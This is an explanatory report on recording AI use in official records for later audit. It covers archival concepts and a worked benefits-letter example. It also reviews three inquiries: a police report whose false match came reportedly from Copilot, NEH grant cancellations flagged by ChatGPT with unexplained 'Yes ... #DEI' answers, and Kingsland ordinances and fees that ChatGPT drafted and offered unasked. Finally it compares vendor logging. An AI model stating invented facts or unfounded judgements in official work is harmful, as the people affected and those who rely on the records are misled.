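# Recording AI involvement in official records for later accountability and audit

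## What a record of AI use must let an investigator establish

Recording AI involvement means keeping enough information for an outsider to reconstruct later how an AI system was used in official work. Government offices and companies use large language models, which generate text in response to text, to draft letters, summarise evidence, sort applications and recommend outcomes. Much of this work ends in an ordinary document with a person's name at the bottom. If someone challenges the document three years later, any account of what the model contributed will depend on the records the organisation happened to keep.

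*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) observes that after an error or harm, organisations often cannot reconstruct which version of a model was live, which data influenced it or who approved its release. The information is scattered across configuration files, vendor documentation and email threads, or nobody recorded it.

Archivists have asked since the nineteenth century what makes a document trustworthy as evidence, and software engineers have developed their own ways of tracing how a program arrived at a result. The two professions share some vocabulary but don't always mean the same thing by it.

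### What makes something a record

*Information and documentation* (2016), ISO's international standard for managing records, defines a record as information that an organisation or person keeps as evidence of business done or obligations met. Records managers therefore use the word more narrowly than in everyday speech, where it means any stored information. A record can be in any format, so a paper letter, a row in a database and a chat transcript can all qualify, although statutory definitions vary.

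Archivists have a reason for trusting such things more than they trust later testimony. A record, as Frontoni, Paolanti and colleagues (2022), in *Trusted Data Forever*, put it, is a natural by-product of activity. The people who made it were getting a job done, so they did not shape it to suit the questions that researchers would bring years afterwards. The same reasoning covers AI material, meaning the prompts, outputs, logs, source data, settings and software that people produce or use in working with an AI system. A log that software writes while an official drafts a letter has this kind of impartiality. A memo on "how we used the AI", composed after the complaint came in, lacks it, however honest the writer. (Impartial is not the same as correct: a log can be wrong, or have holes in it.)

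Archivists look for four qualities in a record:

- **Reliability**: it states what happened. ISO asks for a full and accurate account, made at the time or soon after by people with direct knowledge of the facts or by systems in routine use for the transaction.
- **Authenticity**: it is what it claims to be, and it comes from the sender and the date that it bears.
- **Integrity**: it is complete and unaltered. People may annotate a finished record if they have authority to, but Ohio State University Libraries' *Trustworthy Electronic Records* asks them to mark the addition as an addition.
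- **Usability**: people can find it, open it and make sense of it.

Texts draw the boundaries between these qualities slightly differently. eCFR's *Electronic Records Management* (2009), which sets out US federal rules, puts protection against unauthorised alteration under authenticity, where others would put it under integrity. The distinctions still matter because a document can have one quality and lack another. A letter that the office sent on 3 April and that nobody has altered since is authentic and intact, but if it gives the wrong figure for the claimant's income, it is unreliable on the point the claimant cares about.

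None of the four requires any trace of a model in the letter. An official who signs and sends text that a model drafted has produced an authentic letter by ISO's test, which requires that the named sender created *or* sent it. Evidence of the model's part has to come from provenance instead.

### Two meanings of provenance

For an archivist, provenance concerns who created a whole body of records and in the course of what work. Tognoli and Guimarães, in *Provenance*, trace the principle to a French instruction of 1841, which required archivists to keep together all the documents that came from one institution, family or person. Archives had been sorting papers by theme, which broke up the files. In 1881 the Prussian state archives went further and told their staff to leave records in the order that the originating office had given them. In its *Records in Contexts Conceptual Model* (2023),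 the International Council on Archives still treats these two rules as the traditional core of the principle. The rules matter in practice because a note that reads "approved as discussed" is useful in its original file, next to the minutes of the discussion, but almost useless in a folder labelled "Approvals".

In computing, provenance usually means the history of a single item. *PROV-Overview* (Groth and Moreau, 2013), a guide to the web's standard vocabulary for provenance, defines it as information about the entities, activities and people that produced a piece of data or a thing. The provenance of a chart, for example, might include the script that drew it, the table that the script read and the analyst who ran the script.

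The two ideas have become more similar. Archivists now accept that a body of records can have several creators, and the International Council on Archives describes records as points in a network of people, activities and other records. It also makes a distinction that is relevant to AI use. A set of records has its own provenance, separate from that of each record in it, because writing a letter and assembling a case file are different acts.

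An investigator of AI use needs both the item-level chain of inputs and edits and the office's records, kept together and in order. Even a complete chain for one letter shows only how that letter was produced. The investigator would need the office's records to learn, for example, that the office sent nine thousand other letters from the same template, that a manager had told staff to clear forty cases a day, or that a policy forbade using the tool for refusals. But a benefits office's files may be well arranged and still not show which paragraph of a letter came from a model. Archivists use the term "paradata" for documentation of the tools and procedures behind a record, which falls somewhere between the two.

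AI material makes archival work harder in one respect, because no registry clerk has put the related records in one file. The letter may be in the agency's case system, the prompt with a software supplier, and the reviewer's comments in an email account.

### What happens in a model call

Each exchange with a language model is a *call*, in which software sends the model input and the model returns an output. The input usually includes much more than the user typed.

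The input to an AI model often begins with a **system prompt**, standing instructions written by whoever deployed the tool, such as to use formal English, cite the regulation and never promise payment. Users may never see it, and it changes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, periodically updates the system prompts of its own apps. For current models, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*, it publishes only one version of the core prompt, which applies to some chats with web search turned off. The updates do not apply to software that other firms build on Claude through its programming interface, so an investigator has to ask those firms for the system prompts they used.

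The next item is the **prompt**, the instruction and other text that the user supplies. Some tools insert the user's words into a prompt template, which is prewritten text with gaps to fill.

The software may also add **retrieved context**, which is documents or passages that it looks up by itself. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word and other office programs, does this, according to Microsoft. It searches the emails, chats and documents that the user has permission to see, adds what it finds to the user's prompt, and sends the enlarged prompt to the model. Two officials with different permissions can therefore type the same sentence and send the model different inputs.

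The **model version** is the exact release that does the work. An investigator cannot identify it from a product name alone, as in a note that reads "drafted with Claude". Developers can call a model by a short name, or alias, and Anthropic's developer documentation page *Mendapatkan Model* describes a lookup that turns an alias into a unique model ID.

**Settings** control, among other things, how long and how varied the answers are. When the settings allow variation, the same input can produce different text on a second run.

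The last item is the **output**. The model's response may differ from what the user saw. Microsoft explains in its training material that Copilot processes the response before showing it, running further lookups and security, compliance and privacy checks.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) requires the record to capture the prompt, the retrieved context, the template and the model configuration, because each response depends on all four. If one is missing, an investigator who finds a false statement in the output may be unable to tell whether the model made it up or copied it from a document that the software had fetched. Copilot's default storage is unsafe for some of this material because it keeps prompts and responses in the user's chat history, which, as Microsoft notes, the user can delete.

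### Four questions about one letter

An investigator who arrives later wants to know four things:

1. Did an AI system take part?
2. What did it receive, and what did it return?
3. What did people change or check?
4. Did it alter the decision?

A yes to the first question establishes only *involvement*, meaning that an AI system took part in producing a record or decision. The last question concerns *influence*, meaning whether the record or decision would have been different without the AI. People easily confuse the two, concluding that the AI made the decision because it was used, or that it didn't matter because a human signed the record. An invented case shows how they differ.

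A benefits office pays a housing supplement to people whose income, excluding one-off payments, averages less than £1,600 a month over three months. A claimant sends in payslips for £1,450, £1,450 and £2,320, the last including a one-off bonus of £870. A caseworker opens the file and tells an AI tool to "check the income against the limit and draft the decision letter". The tool adds its system prompt and the three payslips. The model averages the payslips at £1,740, overlooks the rule on one-off payments, and drafts a refusal on the ground that the claimant is £140 over the limit. Without the bonus, the average is £1,450 and the claimant qualifies. The caseworker changes the greeting, cuts a sentence, clicks "approve" and sends the letter.

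An audit log is a time-ordered list of events that a system writes as they happen. If the only surviving record is a log line showing that a caseworker called a model from a particular file at 10:42, an investigator can establish only that AI was involved. The caseworker might have been asking for help with punctuation. If there is no such line, the investigator can establish even less, because the caseworker could have used a chatbot on a private phone.

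If the record also includes the full input and output, the investigator can locate the mistake by seeing that the bonus was in the input and the £140 was in the output. But an output is only a draft until someone acts on it, and the record doesn't yet show that the office adopted this one.

Comparing the draft with the letter fills that gap by showing that the greeting changed and the figure did not. It doesn't show whether anyone checked the figure, because an unchanged figure looks the same whether someone checked it carefully or nobody read it. The approval at 10:51 is little help, since it proves only that someone clicked, not that the caseworker opened the third payslip. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Guarded Commits* that most systems keep human approval as an interface click or an audit entry, and that the logs may not preserve the evidence the reviewer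 looked at.

Even a log showing that the caseworker opened that payslip would not establish whether the draft influenced the decision. The caseworker may have had no view of the claim until the draft appeared, and taken the £140 figure from it. Or the caseworker may have added up the payslips on paper at half past ten, made the same mistake about the bonus, and decided to refuse before using the tool. The call, the draft, the edits and the click would be identical in both cases, but only in the first did the model cause the claimant to lose the supplement.

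The amount of AI text in a letter does not show whether the model's output determined the claim. If a caseworker discarded the AI draft and wrote the letter from scratch but kept the draft's figure of £140, the two would share almost no wording, but the model's output would still have determined the result.

So influence is usually both the hardest of the four to establish and the one the claimant is asking about. Sometimes, though, a scribbled file note such as "went with the assistant's figure" is decent evidence of influence, even if nobody saved the prompt. Archivists were debating in 2020 what else to keep for this purpose. *Archives and AI* (Colavizza, Blanke and colleagues, 2021) reports one proposal from that year, to store an explanation of an automated decision with the record of it. For the housing claim, an explanation of how the model reached £1,740 would show the arithmetic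 but not what the caseworker had in mind at half past ten.

### Who asks, and how long afterwards

Reviewers inside the organisation are usually the first to investigate. Ojewale and colleagues base their argument on two such scenarios: a bank reviews a chatbot's mortgage advice, and a health system reviews visit notes drafted by an AI assistant, each some months after the tool went into use. Even after those few months, the reviewers need to know which version and settings were in use when the tool produced the advice or notes. The health system also needs to know how often clinicians accepted the drafts with minimal edits, which no single patient's file will show.

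Outside investigators arrive after longer and much less regular intervals. Auditors often come within a year or two because accounts close annually, though an audit of a whole programme can reach back further. The timing of court cases depends on filing deadlines. A claimant in England generally has at most three months to seek judicial review of a public decision, while the general limit for civil suits against the US federal government is six years, and appeals can add several more. Inspectors and ombudsmen respond to complaints, so they may arrive within months or only after a pattern has built up over years. Legislators mostly open inquiries once a failure is public, when the earliest decisions may be many years old. Journalists follow no schedule, and may start within a week of a leak or use a freedom-of-information request to look back a decade. Historians come last, since Britain's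 Public Records Act ordinarily allows up to twenty years to transfer records selected for preservation to an archive, and a historian may first open the file long after that.

Different investigators need different information from the record. A court hearing a housing claim cares about one payslip, an auditor wants to know how many refusals contained the same error, and a legislator wants to know who authorised the tool.

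Usability matters more over intervals like these, because offices replace their software and suppliers withdraw models, so the records have to outlast the system that produced them. The US federal rules in the eCFR require agencies to plan for this. When records must be kept longer than the system that holds them will last, the agency has to move them to a new system before it retires the old one, and keep each record linked to its metadata, the information that describes its context and history. If the benefits office moves its letters to one new system and its model logs to another, and drops the case number that connected them, both will survive intact but nobody will be able to match the £140 to the model call that produced it.

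## Three inquiries that had to reconstruct AI use

Between late 2025 and the end of 2026, a police inspector, a federal judge and a freelance reporter each tried to determine what an AI tool had contributed to official work. The inspector was examining a ban on visiting football fans and had almost no material from the AI tool. The judge was ruling on the cancellation of more than 1,400 humanities grants and had a spreadsheet of prompts and answers that the government had handed over. The reporter was tracing the origins of a small city's laws and had nearly three years of the city manager's chatbot sessions.

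None of the three inquiries could determine AI's influence from AI material alone. They relied at least as much on ordinary records, such as meeting videos, emails and the texts officials adopted.

### West Midlands Police: a search known only from testimony

Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on 6 November 2025, and Maccabi's fans were banned from the ground. The ban followed advice from the city's safety advisory group, a panel that considers the risks of large public events. West Midlands Police had briefed the panel about the match. The home secretary commissioned an inspection, and *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) gave preliminary findings on 14 January 2026. Sir Andy Cooke was then chief inspector of constabulary, the official who inspects police forces in England and Wales.

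The inspectors gathered about 200 documents from the force, the council, two national policing units and the Dutch police, who had handled a violent Maccabi match in Amsterdam a year earlier. They carried out 20 interviews, watched recordings of four police planning meetings and two advisory group meetings, and followed two parliamentary hearings.

In a written report to the group for its meeting on 24 October, the force stated that Maccabi had last played in the UK on 9 November 2023, against West Ham United. No such match took place. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told the inspectors that the force had not used AI to prepare the report, and said the same to MPs on the Home Affairs Committee on 6 January. Another interviewee from the force told the inspectors that the sentence about the match came from a Microsoft Copilot search, and called it "an AI hallucination", meaning a false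 statement that a model generates as if it were fact.

Cooke's letter cites no saved prompt, Copilot response or log entry, so the evidence on whether AI was involved consists of two people's conflicting accounts. The Copilot account is more believable because the interviewee named a tool and tied it to a particular sentence, whereas a chief constable who answers for a whole force can be honestly wrong about how a subordinate looked something up. But no one can tell from the interview what the user typed. Copilot might have invented the match in reply to a neutral question, or confirmed it in reply to a question that assumed it had taken place.

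An investigator also cannot recognise AI text by its mistakes. Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the report and links only the West Ham match to AI. Another, the claim that 5,000 Dutch officers had policed the Amsterdam match, looks just as much like a hallucination but has a likely human source. The Dutch commanders told the inspectors that they had deployed 1,200 officers, and that they had mentioned 5,000 to the force when talking about a different match, in Paris. The force's own records of the briefing give a figure of about 2,000. Nobody can now establish who misheard or miswrote what, because nobody recorded the video call of 1 October and the West Midlands attendee threw away his handwritten notes after typing them up as an email.

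The inspectors found the same weakness elsewhere. For a number of key documents, they saw no evidence that officers had made notes at the time; the officers wrote their records much later. Some of the material in the 24 October report had also not gone through the force's intelligence staff, and the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing it. The force therefore skipped a step that might have caught the false match, but it is not known whether anyone tried to look the match up.

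On influence, the dates matter more than anything Copilot returned:

- **7 October**: the officer planning the operation briefs the advisory group orally.
- **10 October**: the force's senior commander for the match sends the group a letter with some inaccurate statements about Amsterdam.
- **16 October**: police brief the group again, and it advises Aston Villa to give Maccabi's fans no tickets.
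- **24 October**: the group reconsiders, this time with the written report that contains the false match.

The false match therefore reached the group in writing eight days after the group had advised the ban. The group does not appear to have heard about it earlier either, because Cooke found from the recording of the 16 October briefing that the police did not mention the report's later inaccuracies. This makes it hard to argue that a hallucination got the fans banned that day.

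It might have reached the police officers who made the recommendation. Cooke assumes that the force's gold and silver commanders, who hold the two senior command roles in a British police operation, already had the inaccuracies in mind when they decided on the recommendation. That is reasonable for the errors in the letter of 10 October. For the West Ham match, it holds only if someone had run the search by 16 October. Cooke gives no date for the search, and a timestamp would settle whether it was run by then.

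The invented match's effect on the meeting of 24 October is harder to rule out. The chair had said that the group would use the report for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue", and the ban was still in force on match day. The invented match may have helped to keep the ban in place, but it was one sentence in a long report, and Cooke attributes the force's position to several things, including fear of widespread protests and confirmation bias about Maccabi's fans.

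A second inquiry, by the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates police misconduct, has since added some detail. It opened in January 2026 and had examined more than 600 pieces of evidence by August. That month, IOPC (2026) announced that it was investigating the conduct of three officers, a staff member and Guildford, who had by then left the force. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI "searches", in the plural, and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The allegation supports the Copilot account, but it is unproven and may never lead to disciplinary proceedings.

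The same update says the 24 October briefing "underpinned the decision to ban Maccabi fans". The briefing came after the original advice, so the phrase makes sense only for the decision to keep the ban after the second look. On this point, the inspectors' recordings are better evidence than a press notice.

### National Endowment for the Humanities: a spreadsheet of answers

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is the US federal agency that funds work in history, literature, philosophy and related fields. In early April 2025, more than 1,400 of its grant holders received letters cancelling their awards, worth over $100 million in total. Scholarly associations, an authors' group and individual writers sued. In May 2026, Judge McMahon of the federal court in New York ruled in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* that the cancellations violated the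 First Amendment and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and that the officials behind them had no legal authority to cancel the grants.

The court nearly decided the case without the AI material. The government first produced 27 documents and presented them as the complete administrative record. All of them came from NEH, and none mentioned a chatbot. McMahon found that they included no explanation, written at the time, of how the grants were chosen, and ordered the government to produce more. It then produced about 3,700 more documents, which showed for the first time that officials had used ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. The plaintiffs were luckier than the police inspectors because the evidence already existed, but they needed a lawsuit and a court order to obtain it.

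The documents show two stages of review. After President Trump issued orders in January 2025 against diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes, NEH staff rated every grant awarded since January 2021 as low, medium, high or "not applicable" for its connection with DEI, environmental justice or "gender ideology". In March two officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting office, took over the review. One of them, Justin Fox, had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "equality" and "melting pot" and sorted the results under headings that included "Craziest Grants".

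Fox then went back to the grants that staff had rated "not applicable" and entered their short descriptions into ChatGPT. Every prompt used the same wording: "Does the following relate at all to DEI ..." The government admitted in its statement of facts that Fox never defined DEI for ChatGPT and was unsure how it interpreted the term.

ChatGPT's answers went into a spreadsheet as "DEI rationales". One grant paid for a history of how the plastics industry got American cities to rewrite their building codes. The answer for that grant began with "Yes", summarised the project and ended with the tag "#DEI", without any explanation of how the project related to DEI. The answer was also yes for a project to recover damaged ancient writings attributed to Moses, based on a phrase about Jewish thought.

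Because the descriptions and the answers survive together, an outsider can check each answer against the description the model was given. In the plastics case, the description gave the model no reason to answer yes. These records are good evidence for the second of the four audit questions, what the system received and returned, but they have gaps. McMahon's account of the facts names the product but not the model version. It also leaves open whether Fox sent the descriptions in one long conversation or started a new one each time. This matters for one of the judge's suggestions, that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that the officials wanted reasons to cancel. It could have done so only if it could see the earlier requests.

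Much of the rest came from depositions, which are interviews under oath before trial. Fox said he aimed to isolate more grants to terminate. His colleague Nate Cavanaugh, asked whether they had looked at the grant applications or other outside sources, answered, "We did not." They had read the descriptions and checked how much money was left. This also answers the third question, at least for what the officials read. They compared ChatGPT's answers with nothing beyond the text ChatGPT had been given.

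The cancellation letters would have misled anyone who relied on them. They cited the agency's priorities and the president's agenda, did not mention ChatGPT, and carried the signature of NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald. In his deposition, McDonald said that DOGE staff had sent the letters from an address outside the agency and had presumably typed his signature too. He had not known that anyone used ChatGPT. When shown some of the rationales, he agreed that they did not identify any DEI in the projects. The government maintained in court that McDonald had made the decisions, but on 1 April 2025 he had emailed Fox that "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding any of the projects".

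Accounts of the case give two figures for the share of grants that ChatGPT flagged. One is 1,057 out of 1,163, or 91%, and the other is 97%. The prompts fill rows 2 to 1163 of the spreadsheet, so there were 1,162 of them, and 1,163 is probably the number of the last row. The share is 91% either way. The 97% is probably the share of grants that DOGE chose to cancel, since it put about 1,477 on its lists for cancellation and spared about 40. That total includes grants that staff ratings or keyword searches had picked out, so the 97% doesn't show how often ChatGPT flagged a grant.

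Judging by these figures, ChatGPT's answer seems often to have made no difference. If it flagged 1,057 grants, it cleared about 105. Only about 40 grants survived, so DOGE must have cancelled at least 60 or so that ChatGPT had cleared, assuming every grant in the spreadsheet was up for cancellation. The emails and testimony fit this. McDonald had asked Fox to let projects continue wherever the rationale showed no DEI component, and Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected the recommendation.

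The case that ChatGPT influenced the decision is stronger for a grant that staff had rated "not applicable" and ChatGPT then flagged, because its answer supplied a new reason to cancel. But Fox and Cavanaugh had told NEH that they were also looking for grants that didn't fit the new administration's priorities, so they might have cancelled this one anyway. McMahon found that DOGE staff selected grants by using the rationales together with keyword searches, DEI ratings and the fact that the previous administration had made the award. That finding was enough to decide a case about the whole batch, but it doesn't establish whether the historian of plastics lost the project's funding because of that "Yes".

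### Kingsland, Georgia: an official's whole chat history

In autumn 2026 Steven Hsieh, a freelance reporter, filed public records requests with more than 120 American local governments for the chatbot transcripts behind their laws. Some refused, many are still searching, and a handful sent a few screenshots. The resulting article, Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026), relies mainly on one exceptional reply. Lee Spell, the city manager of Kingsland, a city of about 20,000, exported the history of his free ChatGPT account and sent all 1,974 sessions, from November 2023 to September 2026.

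The export let Hsieh trace a data centre ordinance from the prompt to its adoption. On 23 December 2025, Spell gave ChatGPT rules proposed in DeKalb County, Georgia, and typed "Rewrite this as a new ordinance for the City of Kingsland, Georgia". ChatGPT returned a draft in under a minute. Before the council voted, one member praised the drafting and wondered aloud who had done it. The council adopted the ordinance by three votes to none. News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026) gives the date as 9 March 2026. Nobody had told the council about ChatGPT, according to AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026), and the city had no policy on using AI.

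A reader can compare the county's rules, the chatbot's drafts and the adopted text to see what DeKalb wrote, what ChatGPT added and what Spell changed. Transformer attributes most of the ordinance to ChatGPT, including the preamble and the standards for water and noise. Guillaud (2026), in *Vers des municipalités pilotées à l’IA ?*, adds that Spell accepted the chatbot's suggestions within minutes and contributed no wording of his own. Neither the police inspectors nor the judge could compare texts in this way. The comparison would also help trace mistakes. The ordinance directs large data centres to "heavy industrial" zones, among others, but Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026) points out that Kingsland has no such zone. Anyone with the export can check whether the phrase came from DeKalb's rules or from the model.

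The city's ordinance on backflow, which is dirty water running the wrong way along a pipe, shows AI's influence more clearly than anything else in the three cases. In October 2025 Spell asked ChatGPT for a draft. ChatGPT wrote one and offered to expand it into a full ordinance, and Spell replied "yes" 40 seconds later. ChatGPT then offered a resolution setting fees, followed by a guide for staff and customers, and Spell said yes to both. The session lasted about three minutes, and the city approved the package almost unchanged two weeks later.

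The log shows that the chatbot proposed the fee resolution before Spell asked for one. The city might have set fees anyway, but these particular fees do not seem to have come from the people who run the water system. The water superintendent told Hsieh that a $25 annual registration fee should have been a one-off charge. Downing (2026) reports in *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* that the superintendent also did not recognise another of the fees. According to Guillaud, when Hsieh asked Spell what some terms in a different resolution referred to, Spell suggested asking ChatGPT. The log is better evidence here than Spell's memory, because Spell submitted the text without ever knowing where its details came from.

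It is much less clear how carefully people read the drafts. Spell says that he and his staff review every ordinance, and that they use ChatGPT's text as it stands if it needs no editing. The three-minute sessions show only how long the drafting took, though the AI Governance Institute treats them as a sign that human oversight failed. Two weeks passed between the backflow session and the vote, and a chat log can't record somebody reading a printout. The mistakes that got through are stronger evidence of poor review. For example, a reader who knew Kingsland's zoning code should have noticed the mention of a zone that the city doesn't have.

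An export can hold material that an official file would not, as one of Spell's prompts shows. Georgia law requires a public hearing before zoning decisions, but Kingsland adopted the data centre rules without one. Spell learned of this in April 2026 at a meeting with a river conservation group. Later that day, while drafting a follow-up email to the group, he asked ChatGPT to "reword this without sound like we broke the law". Spell maintains that a hearing may not have been necessary, and the prompt doesn't prove otherwise, since he may only have disliked how the draft read. But he typed it only to get an email written, and archivists trust this kind of by-product.

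The city was more guarded in public. In a notice reported by News4JAX, it said it was reviewing whether further steps "could have or should have been taken" before adoption, and Spell apologised. He then recommended a moratorium on data centres, according to The Current's *Camden set to vote on data center moratorium amid Kingsland rezone vote* (2026), and the council later rescinded the ordinance.

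The export covers only one person's account, so it can't show how colleagues used theirs. It also leaves out any conversations the user deleted. Hsieh had it because Spell chose to send the whole history, while other governments that received similar requests sent a few screenshots or nothing.

| Inquiry | What survived | What it proved | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Midlands Police | Conflicting testimony, the final report, recordings of meetings | The false match reached the advisory group in writing only after the advice of 16 October; one witness attributes it to Copilot | The prompt, the response, the date of the search, any effect on 24 October |
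| National Endowment for the Humanities | A spreadsheet of prompts and answers, emails, depositions | What ChatGPT received and returned; DOGE officials made the decisions that McDonald appeared to sign | The model version; whether a "Yes" cost any particular grant its funding |
| Kingsland | 1,974 chat sessions, the adopted ordinances | How much of the adopted text ChatGPT wrote; ChatGPT proposed the fee resolution unasked | How carefully anyone read the drafts; whether the export is complete |

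## Logging prompts, sources, outputs and agent actions

The West Midlands inspectors never saw a prompt, and the judge in the humanities grants case had prompts and answers but no model version. Software that logged each model call as it happened could have supplied the missing prompts and model version. Such log entries are not hard to produce, but it is harder to decide what they should contain and to get officials to use tools that write them.

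### One call, field by field

The best place to write the log entry is the software between the official and the model, because it handles both the input and the output. In the housing case, that is the benefits office's letter tool. When the caseworker asks for a draft, the tool already has the user's identity from the login and the case number from the open file. It assembles the model's input itself and receives the answer along with technical details, such as which model ran and why it stopped writing. It then shows the draft and completes the entry. A careful designer makes the tool write one line before sending the input and another when the answer arrives, so that a crash in between still leaves a record of the call.

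A complete entry for the call at 10:42 might look like this, with invented values:

| Field | Sample entry | Audit question it serves |
|---|---|---|
| User | Caseworker 0417 | Did AI take part, and at whose request? |
| Time | 14 April 2026, sent 10:42:07, answered 10:42:15 | Did AI take part? Did the call come before the decision? |
| Case number | HS-20931 | Which decision did AI take part in? |
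| Model version | Requested "letters-default"; "examplemodel-2026-03-02" answered | What produced the output? |
| Settings | Temperature 0.2; maximum 1,500 tokens | What produced the output? |
| System prompt | Version 14, full text, including "Average three months' income. Leave out one-off payments." | What did the model receive? |
| Prompt | "check the income against the limit and draft the decision letter" | What did the model receive? |
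| Retrieved passages | Payslips for January (version 1, £1,450), February (version 1, £1,450) and March (version 1, £2,320 including £870 bonus) | What did the model receive? |
| Output | Full draft, including "£1,740, which is £140 over the limit" | What did the model return? What did people change afterwards? |
| Refusal or filter action | None; the model finished normally | Did anything block or cut the answer? |

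(Temperature controls how much the wording varies between runs. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write.)

An investigator can use this entry to find where the mistake occurred. The system prompt included the rule on one-off payments and the March payslip labelled the bonus, so the model had the information it needed but still got the sum wrong. If version 14 of the system prompt had left out the rule, whoever wrote it would be at fault, and every refusal drafted under that version would need checking.

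The time can also help show whether the model influenced a decision. If the case system shows that the caseworker entered a refusal at 10:30, the call at 10:42 can't have caused it. The last field matters because models sometimes decline a request, and safety filters can block a model's output. A claimant's account of domestic violence might trigger such a filter, and without a note of this, an investigator might mistake the missing summary for a gap in the log.

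Retrieved passages are the easiest field to get wrong. If the log contains only a file name and the claimant later replaces the March payslip with a corrected one under the same name, the investigator would open a payslip the model never received. The entry therefore needs the document's version, and the document system must keep the old versions. The entry also needs the passage itself or its exact position, since retrieval software often sends the model only a few paragraphs of a long document. If the rule on bonuses was on page 9 and the software sent page 4, the model never received the rule, even though the log lists the right document.

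### A shared format

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises the data software emits about its own operation, has drafted common field names for model calls. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines fields for a "span", the record of one timed operation, such as a model call or a document search. Separate fields record the model that the software requested and the model that answered. In the examples, the request is for "gpt-4" and the answer comes from "gpt-4-0613", a specific version that a product name or alias does not identify. Other fields record the temperature and the reason the model stopped.

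By default, however, software that follows the conventions does not record the system prompt, the prompt or the answer. OpenTelemetry explains that this text is often large and sensitive, and that the people who maintain a system may have no good reason to read it. For live systems where this is a concern, it recommends storing the text elsewhere and putting a reference to it in the span. This protects claimants' privacy, but if the office deletes the stored text before the log, the log's references will no longer work.

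The format is better suited to finding faults than to auditing decisions. Engineers often keep only a sample of spans, which is enough to find a slow server but leaves no record for a claimant whose call was not sampled. The conventions let software shorten long messages. They specify only an ID and a relevance score for each retrieved document, and the span for a model call has no field for a case number. To use the format for audit, an office has to add the case number and document versions, turn on text recording, and keep every span.

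It would also build on an unfinished standard. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August. Field names have already changed. According to Greptime (2026), version 1.37 replaced separate events for each message with three fields that hold the instructions, inputs and outputs. Anyone reading logs from before and after that change needs to know which version the software followed.

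### What workplace assistants record by default

Most offices buy their AI assistant, so the vendor chooses which fields the log contains. Microsoft 365 Copilot records an audit event for each interaction if the organisation has turned on auditing. According to Microsoft, the event includes the user, the time, the program (Word or Teams, for example) and references to the files Copilot read. It also shows whether Copilot searched the web and whether a policy blocked it from opening a file.

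The event contains only ID numbers for the prompt and the response. The text is in a hidden folder in the user's mailbox (davidrobbins, 2026, *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery*, Microsoft's security blog), and an administrator has to fetch it with eDiscovery, a search tool for legal evidence. The link between event and text isn't always dependable. For agents that customers build in Copilot Studio, Microsoft describes a security dashboard that "attempts to retrieve" the chat text related to the event.

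The Copilot event has fields for the model's name, version and publisher, but they can be blank. Microsoft's *Copilot interaction events overview* gives two sample events. The one from Word has no model details, and the other has the name "DEEP_LEO" without a version. Both samples date from December 2023, so today's events may contain more. An office should check some of its own events before relying on these fields.

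The list of files has had gaps too. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Blocks Graph Access to Non-IPM Folders* notes that Microsoft fixed Copilot audit records after someone reported that file data was missing from them. An empty list in an older event is therefore weak evidence that Copilot read nothing. Even a full list does not record a file's version or the passage that Copilot used. If somebody has edited the file since, the investigator has to use its version history to work out what it contained at the time.

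Administrators can search for the events in Microsoft's Purview portal and export them. A keyword search of the text returns only the messages that contain the keyword, so a search for "£140" in the housing case would find the draft but miss the caseworker's prompt, which mentioned no figure. To export both, the administrator has to select an option that adds the rest of the conversation from the 12 hours before and after the matching message.

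Archiving software from other firms can collect the text through a programming interface, though Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Launches the Copilot Interaction Export API* (2025) describes the interface as slow. Arctera, which makes such software, warns that the interface may return the same answer several times with different timestamps and IDs, so a reviewer might conclude that the caseworker had asked the question repeatedly. The interface can also return messages that appeared only briefly on the user's screen.

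ChatGPT Enterprise includes the message text in the log event itself. OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* describes an append-only log, meaning software can add entries but not change old ones. A sample event from Elastic, whose software collects these logs, includes the user's email address, the time and the full prompt, "Draft a concise release note for v2.3." Each later message includes the ID of the one before it, so a reader can reconstruct the order of a conversation. Elastic lists the model among the data these events cover, although the sample, a user's message, doesn't include one.

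Administrators download the log as files, using an access key. They have to set up these downloads before anything goes wrong, because OpenAI keeps the log for only 30 days. They also have to maintain the setup. OpenAI removed an older route for downloading conversations on 5 June 2026, and an office that relied on it and missed the change would have a gap in its archive from that day.

That log covers the ChatGPT workspace. OpenAI offers a different audit log for developers who build their own tools on its models. It covers administrative changes, such as new users and keys, which OpenAI's *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform* distinguishes from the content of requests and responses. If the benefits office's letter tool ran on this service, the office itself would have to write entries like the sample entry.

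Google's records depend on which Gemini feature the official used. For Gemini inside Docs, Gmail and similar programs, *Gemini for Workspace log events* lists fields for the user, program, action (such as summarising an email thread), time and device. It lists none for the prompt, response or model, though Google notes that the list is not exhaustive. Administrators can export these events to a spreadsheet. For the separate Gemini chat app, they can use Vault, Google's tool for finding and preserving evidence, to search and export full prompts and responses (*Use Vault to search Gemini app*).

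Google (2025) stated in May of that year that it retains no prompts or responses for built-in features such as "Help me write" in Gmail, so Vault can't supply them. If the caseworker had drafted the refusal with that feature, the log could show that Gemini generated text in Gmail at 10:42, but Google would have no copy of the text.

### When the model takes actions

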